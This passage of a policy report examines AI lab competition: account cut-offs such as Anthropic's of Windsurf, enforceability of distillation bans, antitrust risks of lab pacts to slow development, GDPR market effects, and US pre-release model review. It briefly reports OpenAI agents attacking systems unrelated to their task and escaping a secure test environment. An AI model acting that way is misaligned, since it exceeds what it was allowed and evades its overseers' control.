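An agreement to close accounts together would be much riskier for customers. Brookings cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google controlled almost 90 percent of the enterprise market for AI models at the end of 2025. If one lab wrongly flagged a startup and the other two followed, the startup would lose nearly every major supplier at once. No public evidence shows that the labs close accounts together, and Meserole's description suggests they don't. The risk is still a good reason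 for any antitrust exemption of the kind Congress is considering to require that customers can find out about a shared flag and challenge it.

### Why Anthropic cut off Windsurf

In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, an AI coding startup that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy for $3 billion. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of short notice and said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity. Windsurf found other providers for the older Claude models but still lacked access to the new Claude 4 models, according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*.

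Anthropic first said it cut Windsurf's access to Claude because it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, then confirmed that the main reason was OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Anthropic had launched Claude Code four months earlier and was selling it to the same customers as Windsurf.

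Kaplan did not claim that Windsurf was dangerous. But Anthropic could plausibly have cited distillation, because OpenAI was about to own a company that handled a large volume of Claude's answers. Either way, Windsurf would have had its access reduced with little warning and a short explanation it could not check. Outsiders know that the refusal was commercial mainly because Kaplan said so.

Without such an admission, they have to look at how the lab behaves:

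- **Similar customers.** Cursor, another coding tool built largely on Claude, remained a customer. A general worry about coding tools copying Claude would have covered Cursor too.
- **Milder steps.** A lab worried about copying could first ask for a promise not to train on its answers, or for the right to audit.
- **The explanation.** Anthropic's emphasis moved from capacity to the purchase within days. A lab acting on a safety finding should have a record of it from before the cut-off.
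- **What happens afterwards.** If the risk goes away, a lab with a safety reason should restore the supply.

None of these signs is conclusive. A lab might keep supplying Cursor because it trusts Cursor's owners more than it trusts OpenAI, a reason that mixes safety and competition.

Anthropic's later cut-offs were harder to classify. In August 2025 it stopped supplying OpenAI, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had sped up its own development by using Claude through Cursor. Both companies were competitors, but OpenAI's tests compared the models on safety as well as on coding and writing. A ban on helping competitors can therefore prohibit work that a safety policy would encourage.

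These refusals probably did limited damage, because the companies could use other models. Brookings judged in March 2026 that the latest Claude, GPT and Gemini models were about equally good at coding, and that Chinese open-weight models offered a low-cost alternative if a lab cut off access. American labs accuse the developers of those Chinese models of copying theirs through distillation. If the labs managed to stop distillation, the open-weight models would probably improve more slowly, and a company that lost access to Claude would have worse alternatives. A competition authority that judged the copying ban and the cut-offs separately would miss that the ban could make the cut-offs more harmful.

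### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Henderson and Lemley doubt that a lab could win a lawsuit over its terms. When they wrote, AI companies had suspended accounts, but none had asked a court for damages or an injunction.

The main difficulty in enforcing bans on copying models is that American copyright law probably does not protect a model's answers or its weights, and labs generally claim no ownership of the answers. A lab would therefore have to sue for breach of contract. American courts readily enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but federal copyright law overrides some state contract claims that would recreate a right copyright does not grant.

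In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, much as a lab does not own its model's answers. In 2024 a California judge reached a similar result when the social network X sued Bright Data for collecting public posts. Other courts follow a 1996 ruling that usually allows such contract claims, so a lab's chances of enforcing a ban on copying its model depend partly on where it sues.

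Henderson and Lemley think terms against harmful use, such as impersonating people or writing malicious code, are more likely to be enforced than bans on building competing models. Terms against harmful use protect the public from harms other than copying. They would lose this advantage if a lab used them to disguise a commercial restriction. A distillation ban that applied only when the copier lacked adequate safeguards might therefore be easier to enforce than current bans.

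Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A company that buys Claude's answers from a reseller has not agreed to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic could sue the reseller, if it could find one able to pay damages, but would struggle to prove its losses.

None of this would have helped Windsurf, because a lab does not need a court's permission to close an account. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that use many unenforceable ones. This could reassure researchers who avoid legitimate work for fear of a lawsuit, but it would not require labs to supply anyone. Labs might respond by relying more on classifiers and account closures, which customers find harder to challenge.

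### What competition law can reach

Brookings argues that US antitrust law rarely helps companies that lose a supplier this way. That seems right about Windsurf, since one company made the decision alone and Windsurf could turn to other suppliers. Courts have also rejected antitrust claims from companies that wanted access to a website's data.

That view is less convincing about the contract terms. Henderson and Lemley point out that courts are more suspicious of a company that supplies customers only if they promise not to compete. In 2024 a court let a case proceed against LinkedIn for allegedly giving better data access to firms that made such a promise. The labs' terms look rather similar. A challenger would still have to prove market power, and Anthropic's estimated 40 percent share of the enterprise market at the end of 2025 is modest for that purpose. The European Commission considers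 dominance unlikely below 40 percent.

Brookings supports a new rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. Under such a rule, Windsurf could have asked why Anthropic still supplied Cursor, and Anthropic would have had to give a reason beyond OpenAI's interest in Windsurf. A lab could still cut off anyone who distilled its models, as long as it treated all offenders the same way.

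The leading AI labs faced an antitrust complaint in September 2026, but CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) reports that it concerns their agreement to slow down AI development, not refusals to supply.

### How Congress might strengthen the bans

The bill furthest along in the spring was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans introduced on 15 April. It targets foreign adversaries that extract the key features of closed American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0, according to the policy institute IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The bill would have the government assess distillation attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).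 The day after the vote, the White House issued a memorandum on the same threat.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that broadly supports the bill, thinks its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies on breaches of a lab's terms of service. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted a later draft in June that treats training as legitimate if it follows the model owner's terms. A lab could then put more conduct at risk of sanctions by rewriting its terms, and the government would be backing terms that American courts might refuse to enforce.

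Henderson and Lemley would rather have a statute define the harmful uses itself. For distillation, a statute could prohibit using fake accounts, hiding identities and sending millions of coordinated requests, which were the subject of Anthropic's strongest complaints. That would cover the campaigns Anthropic described without making every breach of a no-competition clause a national security matter. The law would largely not apply to American rivals, so a company in Windsurf's position would still depend on its supplier's goodwill.

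## Agreements between labs to slow down or cooperate on safety

Anthropic reduced Windsurf's supply and capped some of Claude's skills without its competitors' agreement. Competition law is much stricter about agreements between competitors than about one company's own rules. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading labs limit the pace of AI development together, and six days later four subscribers sued.

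### Why a joint rule is riskier than one company's

A company acting alone rarely breaks the Sherman Act unless it has monopoly power. Section 1, the basis of Singh's criticism of Project Glasswing, applies even to agreements between companies with modest market shares. Article 101, the EU's rule on agreements, also applies when none of the companies is dominant.

American courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, but they accept no justification for the few kinds that are illegal per se. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts sometimes make exceptions when they have little experience with a type of arrangement or when the product could not exist without the agreement. Sports teams, for example, have to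 agree on rules before they can sell games.

A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because the labs agree not to develop or release products for a while. If they only warn each other about attacks or compare test results, each lab can still sell what it wants, and a court would probably weigh the agreement's effects on competition.

A safety motive may not make an agreement lawful, even under the rule of reason. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, discusses an association of engineers that banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because AI's worst risks fall largely on people who are not party to any sale.

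The earlier example of a lab that earns an extra $150 million a month while its model leads helps explain the suspicion of these agreements. If the lab pauses alone for three months, its competitors can use that time to catch up, which could cost it $450 million. Its customers lose less, because they can switch to a competitor that kept going. If all the labs pause together, the lab keeps its lead and its $450 million because its customers have no better model to switch to.

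### The proposals of 2026

In June, Anthropic's research institute published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. The institute wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, a bill from Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for labs that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). As Mills describes it, the exemption would not protect an agreement to slow down.

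Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other reason for concern was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The essay proposed three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone.
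- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training, and that some forms of coordination in the second step were legally difficult and would need government support. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. On 21 September OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards.

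President Trump had dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", but on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them and form a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, though the accord's text suggests that Congress or regulators might later adopt the measures.

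*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the companies would "police themselves" and also be "policing each other". The difference matters in antitrust law because a company that hires an auditor to check its own controls restricts nobody else, whereas competitors that punished each other for releasing a model too early would be enforcing a limit on output. The measures the Associated Press describes are self-policing, so the accord carries little antitrust risk. However, it gives the labs no protection if they go further, because it does not legally require them to do anything.

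### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under Section 1 in a federal court in northern California on 18 September. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they seek an injunction and damages of three times the loss they prove.

The complaint relies mainly on public statements by the companies' leaders. It presents Amodei's essay as an offer that the others accepted (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Within about an hour, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman then agreed with Amodei and committed OpenAI to the first step, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward.

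The plaintiffs also allege private cooperation. Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed a statement in July about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone, and a working group had met regularly since then. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been working together for several weeks.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. If the court treats the alleged agreement as illegal per se, the plaintiffs do not need to show bad faith. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear of losing control of AI but objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

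The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and the companies' decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent. The request is weak evidence, since a careful company would ask for a waiver if the law was unclear. Altman's refusal to wait helps the plaintiffs more, but only if the work OpenAI began involved limiting its products.

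**How subscribers would have lost money.** Subscription prices did not rise, so the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that customers pay the same for a product that improves more slowly. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a product that would be worth $30 a month to them by next summer with full competition, but only $28 with the slowdown. They would have to pay $18 to get an equally good deal, so the overcharge is $2 a month, or $24 a year. Tripling the damages brings that to $72 per subscriber, so a million subscribers would be owed $72 million.

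The $30 figure is hard to prove because nobody can observe how good the product would have been. A subscriber whose product is worth $25 today will still get a better one next summer, so the plaintiffs would have to persuade a jury that it should have been even better.

The plaintiffs also have to prove that there was an agreement to slow down. According to Felstead's paper, courts do not find a violation when competitors merely anticipate and match each other's behaviour. Altman committed OpenAI to outside evaluators, which does not limit any company's output, and Amodei put joint limits on progress in a later step. Lehane's confirmation is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, but cooperation on testing would be much easier to defend than cooperation on release dates. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because the allegations of private cooperation name only the other three companies.

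The plaintiffs concede in the complaint that they could not yet point to a worse product, because the alleged agreement dates from September and models take months to develop. They argue that the agreement had already changed the companies' incentives to invest in and release new models.

Anthropic's November release of Claude Fable 5.2, which was newer and cheaper than Fable 5, makes a slowdown harder to prove. But Anthropic had capped that model's ability to speed up AI development, and the plaintiffs could present this as the pact's first result. The cap did not break Section 1 if Anthropic chose it alone, but it could be evidence of a violation if Anthropic adopted it under an understanding with OpenAI and Google. Customers could not tell which had happened, so the case may depend on records that only the companies have.

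As of 3 October, the companies had not responded to the complaint and the court had not certified a class. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### Three agreements compared

The antitrust risk depends on what the labs agree to do. The table compares three agreements they might plausibly make.

| | Share data about attacks | Use the same test before release | Pause training |
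|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Nothing that a lab may sell | Possibly when a lab may release a model | Whether a lab may build a better model |
| Who outside the group is harmed | Labs that get no warnings, and customers whom a member wrongly flags | Small labs, if members design the test around their own models | Customers, who wait longer for better models |
| Likely treatment by US courts | Rule of reason | Probably rule of reason, with more risk if a failed test blocks release | Serious risk of per se illegality |
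| Would government supervision change the answer? | Only a little | Yes, if an impartial body sets the test | Only if a law requires or permits the pause |

If one lab finds criminals using its model to write malware, it can warn other labs to look for the same people. These warnings reveal little about a lab's prices or plans if they leave out customer names and details of unreleased models. The main competitive harm is to labs that don't receive them. A small lab outside the group stays exposed for longer and may look less safe to its customers. The same problem arises with the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of information on distillation. Supervising the sharing would hardly affect whether it is legal, but a government could require the group to warn outsiders too.

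Suppose the labs agree on a common test of how much their models would help someone make a biological weapon. If they promise only to publish the results, buyers get more information and each lab still decides when to release its models. But a promise not to release a model that fails is an agreement to keep some products off the market.

In that second version, whoever sets the limit has a lot of power. On an invented scale where a lower score is safer, suppose three members' models score 20, 25 and 30 and an outsider's model scores 40. A limit of 35 affects only the outsider. That might be right if the danger begins at 35, but the members would have an obvious reason to choose it even if it didn't. An independent body could set the limit before seeing anyone's scores.

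American courts judge standards bodies' work on standards under the rule of reason, which gives those bodies some protection. The European Commission prefers impartial standards, so OpenAI's proposal for common standards would be easier to defend if outsiders could help write them.

Unlike most of the measures in the earlier cases, a pause among the leading labs helps competitors outside it, because they can catch up. If foreign models are four to six months behind, as Meserole said, a five-month pause by American labs would use up roughly their whole lead. The leading labs therefore have a reason to want a pause to bind everyone, and a pause that did could preserve the labs' ranking at the time it began.

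Felstead's paper examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other labs then stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. There are four versions:

- **Voluntary.** Each lab decides for itself, though under public pressure. OpenAI paused training in September after its agents escaped a secure test environment, and a decision like that raises little antitrust concern.
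- **By contract.** The labs promise each other to pause. This carries the greatest risk, and the features that would make the promise credible, such as notification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.
- **Through a shared auditor.** Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells the others to pause when one lab fails. This is easier to defend because the auditor applies objective tests, but one lab's failure would still hold back another's product.
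- **By law.** A statute requires the pause, and complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

The second version would become the fourth only if the government ordered the pause or Congress allowed it; having an official in the room would not be enough.

OpenAI's charter shows how easily a unilateral promise can become an agreement. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building highly capable AI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a competitor without the competitor's consent. The clause is too vague to show when it would apply, so this remains a theoretical problem.

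### Whether the labs need an exemption

Felstead's argument for legal protection depends on what a lab's lawyers would advise, because even cooperation that courts would eventually approve can lead to years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can seek treble damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. *Buist* supports this part of the argument because it came less than three months after Felstead predicted, in a June article, that antitrust law could stand in the way of a pause.

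The evidence that labs avoid useful cooperation is mixed. The Frontier Model Forum has been cautious about discussing distillation, and when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones, perhaps for legal reasons. But in September OpenAI said it would not wait for an exemption, and it was already working with two competitors. The legal risk probably discourages some kinds of cooperation much more than others.

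*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes several remedies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover pauses in development. Felstead would allow only restrictions demonstrably linked to a risk, through a transparent, time-limited process that is open to review. For information sharing, Felstead's model is a 2015 law that exempts exchanges about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law, an approach similar to that of the Banks–Schiff bill.

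The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. They have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. Meanwhile, a lab could request a business review letter, as Singh suggested for Glasswing. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

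Opponents distrust the people asking for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and want a different structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's essay gives this suspicion some support by presenting coordinated pacing as a way to do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a sincere lab would want this too, since more careful labs would otherwise lose business to less careful ones.

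Mills also cites Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, among the critics of the large labs' position. Smaller labs have the most to fear from common standards, which they may have to meet without having helped write them. A small lab could gain from a pause if it were free to keep working. An exemption that covered both standards and pauses would therefore need different safeguards for each.

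### What antitrust officials said

Officials on both sides of the Atlantic addressed the question in September. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. The headline indicates that the enforcer thinks competition reduces the risks of AI, while Amodei thinks commercial rivalry makes them worse. Both may be right about different risks, because competition lets customers leave a careless lab and keeps any one company from controlling the technology, but it also rewards releasing a model before the safety work is finished.

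A senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. That is sensible, since the labs have published no detailed agreement, but it gives them little reassurance. Even a friendlier statement would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI firms, described in Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026), began the day after the White House accord. The investigation concerns risks to consumers from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not settle what those companies may agree among themselves. That question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented a debate on whether existing law could already identify genuine, narrow safety cooperation.

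The case for a narrow exemption is strongest for attack data, because sharing it restricts competition little and delays can be harmful. Congress could reduce the harm to outsiders by requiring members to pass warnings on to them. The case is much weaker for a pause, because an exemption would let the labs decide when their customers get a better product. Felstead does not want a general exemption either. He considers legislation that requires a pause the cleanest solution, but unlikely in the near term.

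### From a waiver to legislation

By 30 November, Amodei was also asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken other first steps alone. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

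In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter rules and that complying with a federal law should not shield labs from lawsuits over harm. These conditions make the proposal more credible as a safety measure, because labs would accept new duties without gaining general immunity.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Dario's proposal does not go far enough. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, an agreement among American labs alone would add little safety, and the harm to their customers would be hard to justify.

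A law requiring labs to slow down would solve the antitrust problem but would also bind companies that had not asked for it, so whether it protected the leaders would depend on its design. A limit that applied only above a set level of capability would slow the strongest labs and let smaller ones catch up to that level. A cap on every lab's rate of progress would keep the smaller labs as far behind as they were when the law took effect.

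## Privacy law and AI release review as burdens that large firms bear more easily

A law can unintentionally favour large firms, even if they had no part in writing it. If complying costs every firm about the same amount, the firm with the most customers can spread that cost most widely, and smaller competitors lose ground. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which was enforceable from 25 May 2018.

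The GDPR applies to any firm that targets people in the EU, wherever the firm is based. It counts cookie identifiers and IP addresses as personal data and requires firms to process no more of this data than they need. Firms must also audit how they handle it, report breaches and let people see, correct or erase their records. A fine can reach 4 percent of a firm's worldwide annual revenue.

### How websites responded

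Most websites use outside companies, called vendors, to sell ads, count visitors or host videos. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor directly, so researchers can load a page and see which vendors the site uses. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) did this for about 27,000 popular sites in *Privacy & market concentration*. They scanned the sites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, using a connection that made the researchers appear to be in France.

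Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15 percent. Most of the drop came in the first few days, so the law is a much more likely cause than a gradual change in technology.

Sites dropped some vendors more than others. Johnson and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. If three vendors serve 600, 200 and 200 sites, their shares are 60, 20 and 20 percent, and the index is 4,400. If each vendor then loses a tenth of its sites, the index stays the same. But if the largest loses 5 percent of its sites and the others each lose 30 percent, the largest vendor's share rises to 67 percent and the index to about 5,040.

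For all vendors together, the index rose by 17 percent in a week, from 146 to 171. Both figures are very low, partly because they lump together vendors that don't compete with each other. The separate markets are more informative:

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site, 1 week after | Vendors per site, 27 weeks after | Concentration, 1 week after | Concentration, 27 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
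| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for the entire increase in overall concentration. Google's share of all links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent, and Facebook's from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. Among the remaining vendors, concentration fell by 6 percent. Both companies still lost business, and the share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78 to 72 percent. A larger share of a smaller market doesn't prove that Google made more money. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices, but they cite a Wall Street Journal report suggesting that both companies' revenue grew faster than Europe's digital ad market in 2018.

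Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, reached a similar conclusion from different data. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Websites used outside technology vendors less, including websites the law didn't cover, and less popular sites cut back the most. All the vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics.

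Peukert and colleagues studied the pages shown to American visitors, while Johnson and colleagues studied the European versions, so it is reassuring that their results agree. But neither team had an unaffected group of sites for comparison, because the law changed behaviour well outside Europe. The longer record helps a little, because it shows vendor use growing by about 6 percent in the year before the deadline, so the sudden fall did not continue an existing decline.

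### Why the small vendors lost out

Part of the burden is a fixed cost, which is the same for firms of any size. If audits and paperwork cost €200,000 a year (an invented figure), a vendor with 10,000 client sites pays €20 per site, while one with 100 pays €2,000. Unlike the rule in the worked example, a fixed cost doesn't change the cost of serving one more client. The damage comes later, when small vendors close or new ones decide not to start.

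Consent rules could also favour well-known firms, because a valid request has to name every company that will receive the data, and people may be more willing to accept names they recognise. This seems to have mattered little in 2018, although economists had predicted that it would concentrate markets. Johnson and colleagues found that the concentration index rose by 25 points both among sites with a consent tool and among sites without one. This may be because sites did not show the names upfront. In an August 2018 survey of 1,000 popular European sites, none listed its vendors in the first window that visitors saw.

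The sites' own choices explain more. A site that shares data with a careless vendor takes a legal risk, so it has a reason to keep the vendors it trusts. When sites that used both Google's ad platform and a competitor's dropped one, they kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Sites did this even though Google and Facebook had not joined the industry's common system for passing on visitors' choices, which made them harder to use lawfully. The data can't show whether sites thought Google was legally safer or whether they earned more from its ads.

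The way the law sets fines probably led sites to drop more vendors. Sites with only a few European visitors dropped about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European ones. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site that earned little in Europe risked as large a fine as one that earned the same total entirely there. A cap based on European revenue would have reduced this effect, but it would also have weakened the threat to large foreign firms.

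### Apps that disappeared and apps that never came

The GDPR may have done more lasting harm by discouraging new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones halved in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimated that the law reduced both app use and consumer surplus by about a third in the long run.

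The figure for apps that disappeared is less reliable than the figure for the fall in new apps. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) objects that the study has no control group and omits a key variable, so it probably overstates the exits, and that other factors may explain them better. Many of those apps may also have had hardly any users. The fall in new apps matters more for competition, because a successful challenger must first enter the market. But the lack of a control group weakens that finding too, and a store-wide total doesn't show that large developers gained.

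### How long it lasted, and the missing benefit

By December 2018 the average site had about as many vendors as before the law, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. Only advertising stayed noticeably different. Johnson and colleagues warn against reading too much into the later figures, because vendor use was growing anyway and would probably have been higher without the law.

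Competition recovered as sites went back to sharing data with as many companies as before, so at least part of the privacy gain faded. Regulators did little to prevent this. They fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. When France's CNIL acted, it fined the largest firms most. It fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020, and the newspaper Le Figaro's website €50,000 the following July.

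None of the three studies puts a value on the privacy people gained. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers lost a third of their surplus from using apps, and any benefit from better privacy would have to be subtracted from that loss. As in the worked example, the value of the protection can decide whether a rule does good or harm overall.

Privacy gains are hard to measure. Samuel Goldberg explains why in *Balancing Act*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). When a website records fewer visits, fewer people may have come, which is an economic loss, or the site may have stopped recording some of them, which is the purpose of the EU's data protection law. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that European apps became less intrusive. On the web, the gain was smaller than the law should have produced because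 many sites loaded cookies before visitors had answered the consent request.

### Washington starts reviewing models

The GDPR applied to small websites as well as Google, but when the US government began reviewing AI models in 2026, it started with the leading labs.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order described this access as voluntary and stated that it created no licensing requirement. According to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created one, because the order invoked no statute authorizing it and Congress had not passed such a statute.

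On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to make the company withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because an online service can't easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

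OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default but saw it as the best route to a wider release.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the June shutdown was aimed at Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration for almost a year over safeguards on military uses of Claude. The limit on GPT-5.6 weakens that theory, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated it as settling whether the government was singling Anthropic out. But the limit doesn't fully refute the theory, because OpenAI got to negotiate a smaller launch, while Anthropic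 had to pull a product that customers were already using.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's AI release review a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar view by 26 June. The government reportedly finished its review framework in early August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

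A proper licensing law would at least set out what standard companies have to meet, how long a decision takes and where to appeal. The 2026 system gives the government much of the power of a licensing authority without binding it to such rules. A government that controls access to a market should arguably be at least as open about its criteria as a dominant firm has to be in Europe.

### Who pays for the review

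So far, the release review has done little to protect the leading labs from smaller ones, because the leading labs bore its costs first. If Anthropic's lead was worth $150 million a month, as in the earlier example, 19 days off the market cost it about $95 million, and its customers could meanwhile go to OpenAI or Google. A small developer whose models were well behind the frontier had no model to withdraw.

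That could change when a smaller company catches up. A large lab can keep selling its older models during a review, but a startup whose only model is under review has nothing to sell. If it spends $3 million a month and has $18 million in the bank, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of its money before the first sale. Secret criteria make this worse, because a company with a Washington office can ask officials what they want, while a newcomer has to guess. Axios describes the policy as case-by-case interventions without clear rules that create major uncertainty.

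The review affects the labs' customers more immediately. The organisations that the government approved for GPT-5.6 could use the newest model while their competitors waited, much as happened with Project Glasswing. The Foundation for American Innovation described them as a small set of American companies. A system that delays the labs can therefore still strengthen large, well-connected companies that buy from them. Foreign customers were hurt most, because the Commerce Department's rule excluded them outright. RANE thinks such restrictions could help Chinese developers win their business.

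### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets lawmakers or regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Critics use the term for two different accusations against the leading AI labs. Some say the labs want expensive rules to keep out smaller competitors, and others say they want weak rules to protect themselves from stricter ones.

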